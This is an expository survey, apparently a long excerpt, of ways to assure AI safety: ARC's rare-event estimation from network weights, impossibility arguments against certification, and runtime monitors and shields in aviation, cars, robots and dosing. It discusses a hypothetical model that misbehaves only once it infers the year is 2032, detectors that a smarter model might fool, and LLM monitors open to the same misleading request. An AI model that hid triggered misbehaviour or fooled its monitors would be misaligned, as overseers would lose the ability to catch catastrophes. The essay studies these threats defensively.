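The Alignment Research Center wants to know how often a whole model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector, perhaps a team of language models that investigate the model's work, that outputs 1 if the model has done something catastrophic and 0 if it has not. They then search for kinds of input that maximize the detector's average output, while they train the model to keep it low. That average is the probability of catastrophe, and sampling can't measure it when it is tiny.

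In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies. The model might have three neurons that each check one detail, such as the president's name, and misbehave only when all three are active. An algorithm that found this structure in the weights could account for the possibility of all three being active, even if nobody could write a newspaper that activated them together.

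If each neuron is active for one input in a million, and the three are independent, the probability of misbehaviour is

0.000001 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 10^−18

Testers would need about a billion billion samples to see it happen once, but they could estimate the three separate probabilities with a few million. A person can understand this example, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complex for people to understand. It therefore wants to give the explanation to an algorithm, which would estimate the probability.

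### An average worked out from the weights

The tiny network from earlier sections shows how to estimate an average without running any samples:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has a mean of 1/2 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1/12. The sum x1 + x2 has a mean of 1, and the difference x1 − x2 has a mean of 0. Both have a variance of 1/6.

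The sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves its mean at 1. For the difference, we keep only the mean and variance and pretend that its values follow a bell curve. When a bell curve is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation of σ, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π). Here σ is the square root of 1/6, or about 0.408, which gives 0.163. The estimate for the network's average output is therefore

1 − 0.163 = 0.837

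The exact answer is 5/6, or about 0.833. The error comes from using a bell curve to approximate the distribution of x1 − x2, which is actually triangular. Still, a tester would need to run the network on about 15,000 random inputs to expect an error this small. Our estimate may have been close by luck, so a fair comparison averages the errors over many networks.

Estimates of this kind go wrong when they miss a connection. ARC gives the example of three random bits, each equal to 1 half of the time, in the expression

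(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3)

Each bracket is true one time in four, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the expression is true exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both brackets contain x2. An explanation, as ARC uses the word, supplies the facts that an estimator needs to avoid such errors.

### The matching sampling principle

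ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, sets a standard for these estimates. If a tester runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network design has an estimator that can do at least as well in about the same computing time:

expected squared error ≤ V/N

For an event that happens half the time, V is 0.25. With enough compute for 10,000 runs, the estimator would typically have to come within half a percentage point of the true rate.

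The estimator may use an explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights. An explanation for a single question could just contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large family, using the same explanation for every question. The estimator's error only has to be small on average over the questions.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet define formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator would start from a guess of one half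 and correct it only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%. The true share is very close to half, so the mechanistic estimate is more accurate in this case.

ARC defends the conjecture by arguing that any surprising regularity has a reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 49% of cases instead of the expected 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. But the output might depend on only ten of the bits. Given an explanation that states this, the estimator could find the exact percentage by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

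Someone still has to find the explanation before a machine can check it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights hid a mechanism this well, no analysis of the finished network could find it. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to follow the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes that this would take no more compute than the training itself, which would roughly double the total.

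### What ARC has achieved with random networks

In May 2026, ARC published its best result so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the kind of plain network used in the examples above, with random weights and with inputs drawn at random from a bell curve.

Their method extends the calculation we did by hand. For each layer, it estimates the mean and variance of each neuron's value and how pairs of neurons vary together. Versions that use more compute add similar statistics for groups of three or four. The algorithm computes each layer's statistics from the weights and the previous layer's statistics, without running any inputs through the network.

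Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof holds only when n is large enough and the required accuracy is fairly high. It also assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.

They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and checked its answers against about 17 billion samples. With the same amount of computation, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked groups of four did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in actual running time because it spends most of that time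 on steps that account for few of the operations.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, estimating how often an output of a random network exceeds a high threshold. With a budget of about 5,700 runs, the method's typical error was below 30% for events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs. Sampling would usually produce no such event, so its estimate would be zero. The method beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

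This is strong evidence that an algorithm can sometimes get more information from a network's weights than from running the network. But a random network has not learned anything, so it has no structure to explain, and the algorithm works without an explanation. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suspect this is because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

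Trained networks are much harder. Hilton describes earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was the model picking an arbitrary word, such as "tree", as its top choice for the next word. ARC's best method based on the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than methods that sample more often from inputs likely to cause the event and then correct for doing so. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown the matching sampling principle to hold for realistic transformers.

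### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks, to show how hard it is to understand a network fully. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers have worked most on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
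|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete, and much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

For a list of two numbers, x and y, the smallest of these networks effectively compares a·x with b·y. The values of a and b depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, the comparison always gives the right answer. In the other two, a and b differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when x and y are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

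ARC also applies a stricter test, called *surprise accounting*. It adds the surprise of the facts that an explanation takes from the weights to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a coin flip. For the explanation of the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the near-equality of a and b. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training needed to find the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

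The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, which it updates as it reads each of the ten numbers. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest (or zero, if that is larger). Others track the maximum with a different number left out. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many connections and no clear role, and the approximate descriptions become less accurate as the neurons become more complex.

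ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network. Like the modular addition network in the previous section, it does a simple arithmetic task, and researchers can describe much of what both networks do. ARC's standard is harder to meet because the explanation has to account for the network's errors as well as its successes, and safety depends on the errors.

### The detector and the guarantee

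Even a perfect estimator would need a function that recognises a catastrophe, as ARC's researchers accept. The *Mike's-Eye View* says the programme needs a mathematically defined function, which may be too slow to use in practice, to score a model's outputs or their effects on the world. It calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

A detector made of language models would be such a function, but a smarter model might fool it. To address this, ARC proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Researchers would explain why the detector normally outputs 0 during training, then flag any input where it outputs 0 for a different reason. For example, a vault camera may show the same image of a diamond because the diamond is there or because a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC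 has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

An estimate can also be badly wrong. In Hilton's example, the three neurons would not be independent, because a genuine newspaper from 2032 would activate all of them. If one input in a million were such a newspaper, the chance of misbehaviour would be at least one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC would reply that a good explanation would include the cause of this correlation. But the matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. A bad explanation could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, whereas in the compact proofs it could only weaken the guarantee.

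ARC argues that a machine doesn't need to check the explanation if it comes from an algorithm that follows the training. A successful method would come with a theorem about its average error over many training runs. That would be a guarantee about the method, but a developer with one model would still have to accept that the estimate for that model might be wrong.

For rare catastrophes, matching the accuracy of sampling is also too low a standard. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, and the estimator has a budget of a million runs. Sampling then has an expected squared error of about 10^−15. An estimator that always estimated a probability of zero would have a squared error of only 10^−18, so it would meet the standard. To be useful for safety, the estimator has to do far better than sampling. ARC has achieved this only for random networks and for the trained network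 with ten parameters.

Finally, the estimator needs a description of the inputs the model will meet. The *Mike's-Eye View* argues that developers can learn about these inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimised to deceive developers, whereas training may have produced a model that deceives them. ARC has done little concrete work on describing the inputs so far.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of at least $100,000 for better estimates on random networks, starting with the eight-layer case where its own methods struggle. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, gave contestants a budget of about 34 billion operations per network. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC wants to solve random networks first and then adapt the solution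 to each step of training, but that "even this first step remains incomplete". The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

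## The case for placing the safety argument in the surrounding system

A lift can be safe even though its cable may break, because a mechanical brake grips the rails if the car starts to fall. Inspectors still check the cable, but nobody has to prove that it will hold. Many safety engineers want to treat neural networks the same way. They assume that a network will sometimes be wrong in ways nobody can predict, so they surround it with simpler parts that people can check, such as a monitor that detects danger and a backup controller that can take over. The evidence that the system is safe then comes mainly from those parts.

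People who hold this view often cite theorems about what no program can check. These theorems support the view, but less strongly than they first appear to.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, says that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is never ordering a car to accelerate into an obstacle.

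For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, orders the car to accelerate into an obstacle. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a network with a fixed number of layers and inputs of fixed size and precision. The theorem's proof depends on programs that may run for ever, whereas such a network always finishes. The network also has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. This is hopeless in practice, because colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels would take 256^3072 runs, a number with 7,399 digits. Even for ordinary software, the theorem only rules out a checker that works on every program, so it didn't stop engineers from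 proving that the seL4 kernel meets its specification.

### A claimed proof that certification is impossible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended, over an unlimited range of inputs. Ideally a verifier would be sound, complete and *tractable*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

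One of the paper's two theorems states that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness of verification, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to language models in use, because their context and precision are limited.

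The other theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them, so the verifier must give both the same verdict. A sound verifier rejects the misaligned system, so it wrongly rejects the aligned one too.

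This argument assumes that a verifier can learn about a system only by running it, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. The difference is decisive in the paper's own example, a system with a single weight θ between 0 and 1:

output = 1 if x > θ, and 0 otherwise

The input x also lies between 0 and 1, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the weight θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and very fast.

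Even a tester who can't read θ can decide every case except θ = 0.05 by testing one input, x = 0.05. Agarwal's estimate of how much a tester must miss avoids this result by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the inputs.

Agarwal also reports an experiment in which a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs was trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 across a square of inputs. Interval arithmetic proved this property for regions covering up to 49% of the square, but not for the larger regions Agarwal tried. Each successful proof still covers infinitely many inputs, which no verifier could check one at a time. The failures may only reflect loose bounds. But the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so the property may be false on the full square, in which case a sound verifier should not approve it. A complete verifier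 could determine whether the property holds, because 32 ReLUs divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and within each piece the network is a plain weighted sum.

Unless P = NP, no verifier is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Agarwal's further claim, that a statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, holds only for people who can't see inside the system. They can't certify it from a finite number of tests unless they assume something about how it behaves on other inputs. Most outside evaluators of commercial chatbots are in this position. Agarwal also rightly advises anyone who makes a safety claim to state which inputs and which property it covers, and what it leaves out.

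### Designing systems that people can check

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can answer the impossibility theorems by saying that engineers only need to verify designs made to be verifiable. A verifier that rejects some safe designs wastes money but doesn't put lives at risk. This reply works well for a controller with five inputs. It doesn't yet help with large language models, because nobody knows how to build one that both performs well and is easy to verify.

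Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, doubts that formal methods can do much with such models. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The competition results support this, since even VGGNet16 is many times smaller. He added that proofs that treat a computer's numbers as exact real numbers are irrelevant to the actual model. In common 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

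Hatfield-Dodds also criticised the proposal to prove safety relative to a world model. Someone must then show that the world model matches reality, so he thinks the proposal shifts the problem without solving it. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they couldn't write the world model. AI systems that write proofs easily wouldn't solve this, because the missing knowledge is about biology.

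Moving a problem can still help if the move makes the problem easier. A model of how far a car travels before it stops is much easier to check than the weights of the network that steers it. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software and wants formal methods to be one part of a portfolio. He doubts only that such software can replace learned models, because it won't match them at the tasks they do best. Safety engineers would keep the learned model for those tasks and put the verified software around it.

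### How a safety standard judges a function

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic equipment working correctly. Engineers who follow it assess the risk of a component in one particular function. In *AI and safety*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) explained that under the standard, engineers may use a neural network if it poses an acceptable risk in its place in the system. If it doesn't, they must take it out or reduce the risk in some other way.

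*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) distinguishes a functional requirement, such as "the temperature should stabilise around 30°C", from a safety requirement, such as "it must never go above 60°C". Suppose a network controls the heating of a piece of equipment, and a separate switch cuts the power at 50°C. An error by the network may spoil an experiment, but the equipment can overheat only if the switch fails too. The engineers then need strong evidence that the switch works, which has only one sensor and one threshold to check, and much less evidence about the network.

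Without the switch, they would need that strong evidence about the network itself, which they could not produce using IEC 61508. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory provide this evidence, but he reports that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

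Testers of conventional software record which lines of code their tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a fault. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. One test of the tiny network from earlier sections would cover all its arithmetic, even in the car that accelerates into obstacles.

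In January 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives non-binding guidance on AI in safety-related systems. The report divides an AI component into a *model*, which represents knowledge, and an *algorithm*, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It compares the algorithm to a software library and suggests that engineers can often handle it with the existing principles of IEC 61508.

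Ladkin objects that this division doesn't fit a network that controls a machine. It produces commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. He takes the "model" to be the controller's picture of the vehicle and its surroundings, so for him the network is the "algorithm", and he finds it implausible that engineers could treat it like other software. A defender of the guidance could reply that the model is the trained network and the algorithm is only the code that runs it. That would remove much of the mismatch, although a network that keeps learning during a flight still wouldn't fit, because the code that changes its weights also affects safety. On either reading, engineers can't find out whether the weights are any good by checking the code.

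Ladkin also notes that the guidance defines neither word. The official vocabulary of electrical engineering defines "algorithm" in two ways, as a fully determined sequence of instructions for calculating outputs from inputs and as a set of rules for solving a problem. The standards therefore contain the same disagreement that Ladkin and Jones had in 2017 over whether an algorithm needs a purpose.

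### Neural networks in flight control

Ladkin's examples of learned controllers come from NASA. In July 1989, the crew of a DC-10 airliner lost all use of the control surfaces and steered towards Sioux City, Iowa, by varying engine thrust. NASA later fitted an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with a system that let pilots use their normal controls while a computer translated their commands into thrust. The MD-11 landed using this system in August 1995. Ladkin states that a neural network did the translation, but this is doubtful, and conventional control software could do the same job.

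The F-15 flights of the early 2000s are a clearer case. NASA modified a fighter so that a neural network adjusted the commands of a conventional controller. NASA wanted pilots to be able to fly a damaged aircraft with their usual control movements, and also wanted to improve some manoeuvres. Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin, who wrote in 2010 that engineers verified such controllers over an "exhaustive state space" by Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo simulation tests randomly drawn cases, so it is not exhaustive. Much of the protection in these experiments came from the surrounding conditions, since human pilots were on board and the aircraft flew over thinly populated desert.

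In his 2018 message, Ladkin concluded from NASA's research that a network with fixed weights might be acceptable for flight control if engineers can find a *Lyapunov function* for it. This is a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. He ruled out networks that keep learning in flight, because nobody can show that they meet the one-in-a-billion target for flight controls.

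### Current rules for aircraft and cars

European aviation guidance now includes protecting a system against its own learned parts. In the 2024 edition, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipates that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. It suggests that they monitor the network's output and, when necessary, disable the AI system and switch to a traditional backup. These measures can make up for gaps in what developers can explain about the network or show about its training, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. EASA also said it would initially accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

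These rules are still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations without a human user present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but if people rely on its output unchecked, the evidence should match the risk. Industry groups are also writing a standard. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft process for certifying aviation products that contain AI.

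The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a low-risk function, in which the pilot always decides, so that the company and the FAA could agree on what evidence to require without exposing a flight to much danger.

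The main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. A network that runs exactly as trained but overlooks a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but don't perform well enough. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a learned component. Fink and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document for the car industry, among the few documents that address machine learning in safety-critical systems. They report that these documents recommend formal methods where the risk is high, but that IEC 61511, the current standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not address neural networks.

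### Monitors and fallbacks

A *run-time monitor* watches a system while it operates and triggers a *fallback* when danger is near, such as braking or handing control to a simpler program. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that engineers already use this arrangement in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

A monitor for a car can be very simple. Let v be the car's speed, d the distance to a stationary obstacle ahead, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the rate at which they slow the car. The car travels v·t before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking, so the monitor should act when

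d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A laser scanner can measure the distance d without recognising the obstacle, and a programmer can write this rule in a few lines and prove that the code follows it. But the braking rate a belongs to a world model, as Hatfield-Dodds would point out. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 90 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would brake 40 metres too late. Engineers can at least measure how well a car brakes in the rain.

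Such a monitor doesn't need to know what the obstacle is. This matters because a car can detect an obstacle without settling on what it is. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car had detected her, but its software kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds. Uber was using its own braking system instead of Volvo's built-in one, and the car braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

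People are often poor monitors. In at least two fatal Tesla crashes that Ladkin describes, the car's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not react.

Felten's idea of an algorithm that monitors its own errors and shuts itself down can work when the right answer soon becomes available, as it does for a weather forecast. A pedestrian detector's error may become apparent only when the car hits someone. The detector could report a confidence score, but the weights that make it overlook a person on a mobility scooter may also produce high confidence that the road is clear. Shutting down must also be safe, as it is for a loan-screening program but not for an aircraft's flight controls. Under EASA's guidance, developers may accordingly have to show that the protective functions are sufficiently independent of the learned component.

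### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose that in a million dangerous situations, the network fails in 1,000 and the monitor misses the danger in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the network's failures, and the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that both use the same camera, which low sun can dazzle, and that the monitor misses half of the network's failures:

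1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

The number of accidents in a million dangerous situations rises from one to 500. The network and the monitor still fail 1,000 times each, so testing them separately would not reveal the increase.

Testing the monitor on the network's failures also requires a lot of data. By the rule of three, a tester would have to see the monitor catch about 3,000 failures in a row to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. If the network fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations, collecting those failures would take about 3 million situations, as many as testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of one in a million. Engineers therefore need some other reason to believe that the network's and monitor's failures are independent, or a proof that the monitor works whenever its sensors do.

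Adding more sensors has the same problem. ONR calculates that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. But all five may overlook a kind of object that was missing from the training data.

### A verified shield for robots

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) designed a robot controller with a part small enough for a verifier to handle. A large model interprets the camera image and the user's instruction. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the robot's next move.

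The researchers verify only the small network. They look for regions of its inputs where it obeys the safety rules for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the rules hold there even if the large model misreads the scene. While the robot is running, a *shield* checks the network's moves only outside those regions and replaces any that are unsafe.

The table gives the simulation results. "Certified" is the share of possible inputs that fall in the verified regions, and "Moves replaced" is the share of moves that the shield changed.

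| Task | Certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, ready-made model | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% | 0.74% |

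The shield prevented every violation. But with the ready-made model, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about one move in 90. A safe replacement may still take the robot away from its goal.

The certificate is also weaker than an ordinary proof. The verifier samples inputs, and the researchers set it to establish, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That percentage is a share of the region's possible inputs, regardless of how often the robot encounters them, so a robot that spent much of its time in the unsafe part could still collide often.

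Corsi and colleagues then tried a version of the system on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it, while the success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

### When danger is hard to measure

A monitor needs its own definition of danger. This can be a distance for a robot, a dose for a drug pump, or a temperature for a heater. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their safety rules do not cover hazards that a robot would have to recognise from the scene, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table.

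Most of a chatbot's hazards are of this kind. No sensor can measure whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a poison. A list of forbidden words would block a first-aid leaflet that names the poison and allow a recipe that avoids the name. Developers can use a second language model as a monitor, but nobody can verify that model either. If both models learned from similar text, the same misleading request may fool them both, so a joint failure rate of one in 2,000 is more realistic than one in a million.

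Simple software can still limit a language model's actions. If the model works as an agent, a program can cap its spending at $100, keep it out of a customer database, or require a person's approval before it deletes a file. Engineers could prove that those limits hold. But an agent with permission to send emails can send a fraudulent one without breaking any of them, and a program that blocked only fraudulent emails would need a definition of fraud.

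## Whether "safe" can be stated in terms a proof can use

The five views differ first over missing definitions, such as the definition of fraud. A verifier works with the numbers that enter and leave a network, whereas people state safety requirements in terms of pedestrians, consent or harm. Harm also depends on the setting. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* pointed out that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance, even if the two robots move identically.

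Consider a requirement that any carmaker would want to prove: never classify a scene containing a pedestrian as clear road. If x is a picture and f(x) is the network's label for it, the requirement is

for every picture x, if pedestrian(x), then f(x) ≠ "clear road"

A verifier can check the second half, which only compares the network's output scores. The first half requires a formula that defines a pedestrian. Nobody has one, which is why engineers trained the network.

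A proof can't use the network's own output as the correct answer, because the network would then meet the requirement automatically. It could use people's labels, but on labelled pictures, simply testing the network gives the same answer as a proof.

The words "every picture" are also a problem, because nearly all possible grids of brightness values look like static, and it doesn't matter how a car labels static. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation, but add that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers most often approximate it with small regions around the training pictures.

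### Robustness as a substitute

Local robustness needs no definition of a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the original picture, x is any other picture, f now gives the network's output scores, the bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small numbers. The formula requires that a small change to the picture cause only a small change in the output. It doesn't include the correct label, so a network that gives every picture the same scores, with "clear road" highest, satisfies it with δ = 0.

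Researchers usually exclude such networks by also requiring the correct label of the original picture, as in the competition benchmarks. But that label then has to be right for every picture in the region. For example, the original might show an empty, evenly lit stretch of road, and the region might allow each brightness value to change by up to 8 steps in 255, the larger of the two distances in the certified-accuracy figures above. Darkening the pixels inside the outline of a person by 8 steps and brightening all the others by 8 gives a picture within this region. The figure is 16 steps darker than the road, and a driver might well make it out. If a verifier proves that the label "clear road" is robust here, it has proved that the network will also give that label to the picture with the pedestrian.

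The region also excludes most of the changes that matter on a road. If a person in dark trousers moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of the legs change from dark to pale, perhaps by 100 steps. *Science of Safe AI* describes many robustness methods as relying on narrow and artificial threat models, since practical disturbances come from rain, fog and people who alter the scene.

Requiring robustness on all pictures doesn't help. Any picture can become any other in at most 255 moves, each changing brightness values by at most one step. If no such move changed the label, every picture would have the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer version that lets the label change near the boundary between two classes, but the network that always answers "clear road" passes that version too.

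A failed robustness check shows that a network has made an error, even without a definition of "pedestrian". If the network changes its answer when nothing visible has changed, at least one of its answers is wrong.

### Requirements on physical quantities

The problem does not arise for the ACAS Xu collision-warning networks, because their inputs are already physical quantities, such as distance and speed. Cordeiro and colleagues quote one requirement, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the one it is advising. An engineer can write this as ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the output.

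In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to medicine. They trained a small network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. They wanted to prove that the drug level never passes a toxic limit, however many doses the patient receives.

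Existing verifiers can't reason about an unlimited number of doses, so the researchers looked for a condition on a single dose that would be enough. In their model of the body, the level rises after a dose, peaks, and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose D:

peak rise = (D/V)·e^(−k·t)

V is the volume through which the drug spreads, k is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and t is the time from dose to peak, which depends on k and on how fast the body absorbs the drug. If c is the level just before the dose, the network must satisfy

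c + peak rise ≤ toxic limit

This is enough because each new dose comes after the previous one has peaked, so the drug from earlier doses is only declining. The total can't exceed c plus the new dose's peak, which the condition keeps within the limit. The next dose therefore also starts from a level within the limit, and the argument repeats. A neural-network verifier checks the condition for all levels up to the limit and for adults within set ranges of age, weight, temperature and white cell count. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that the condition implies safety for any number of doses.

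The property sets no minimum dose, so a network that always prescribed a trace of vancomycin would satisfy it while the infection spread. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the method, so they trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats anyone.

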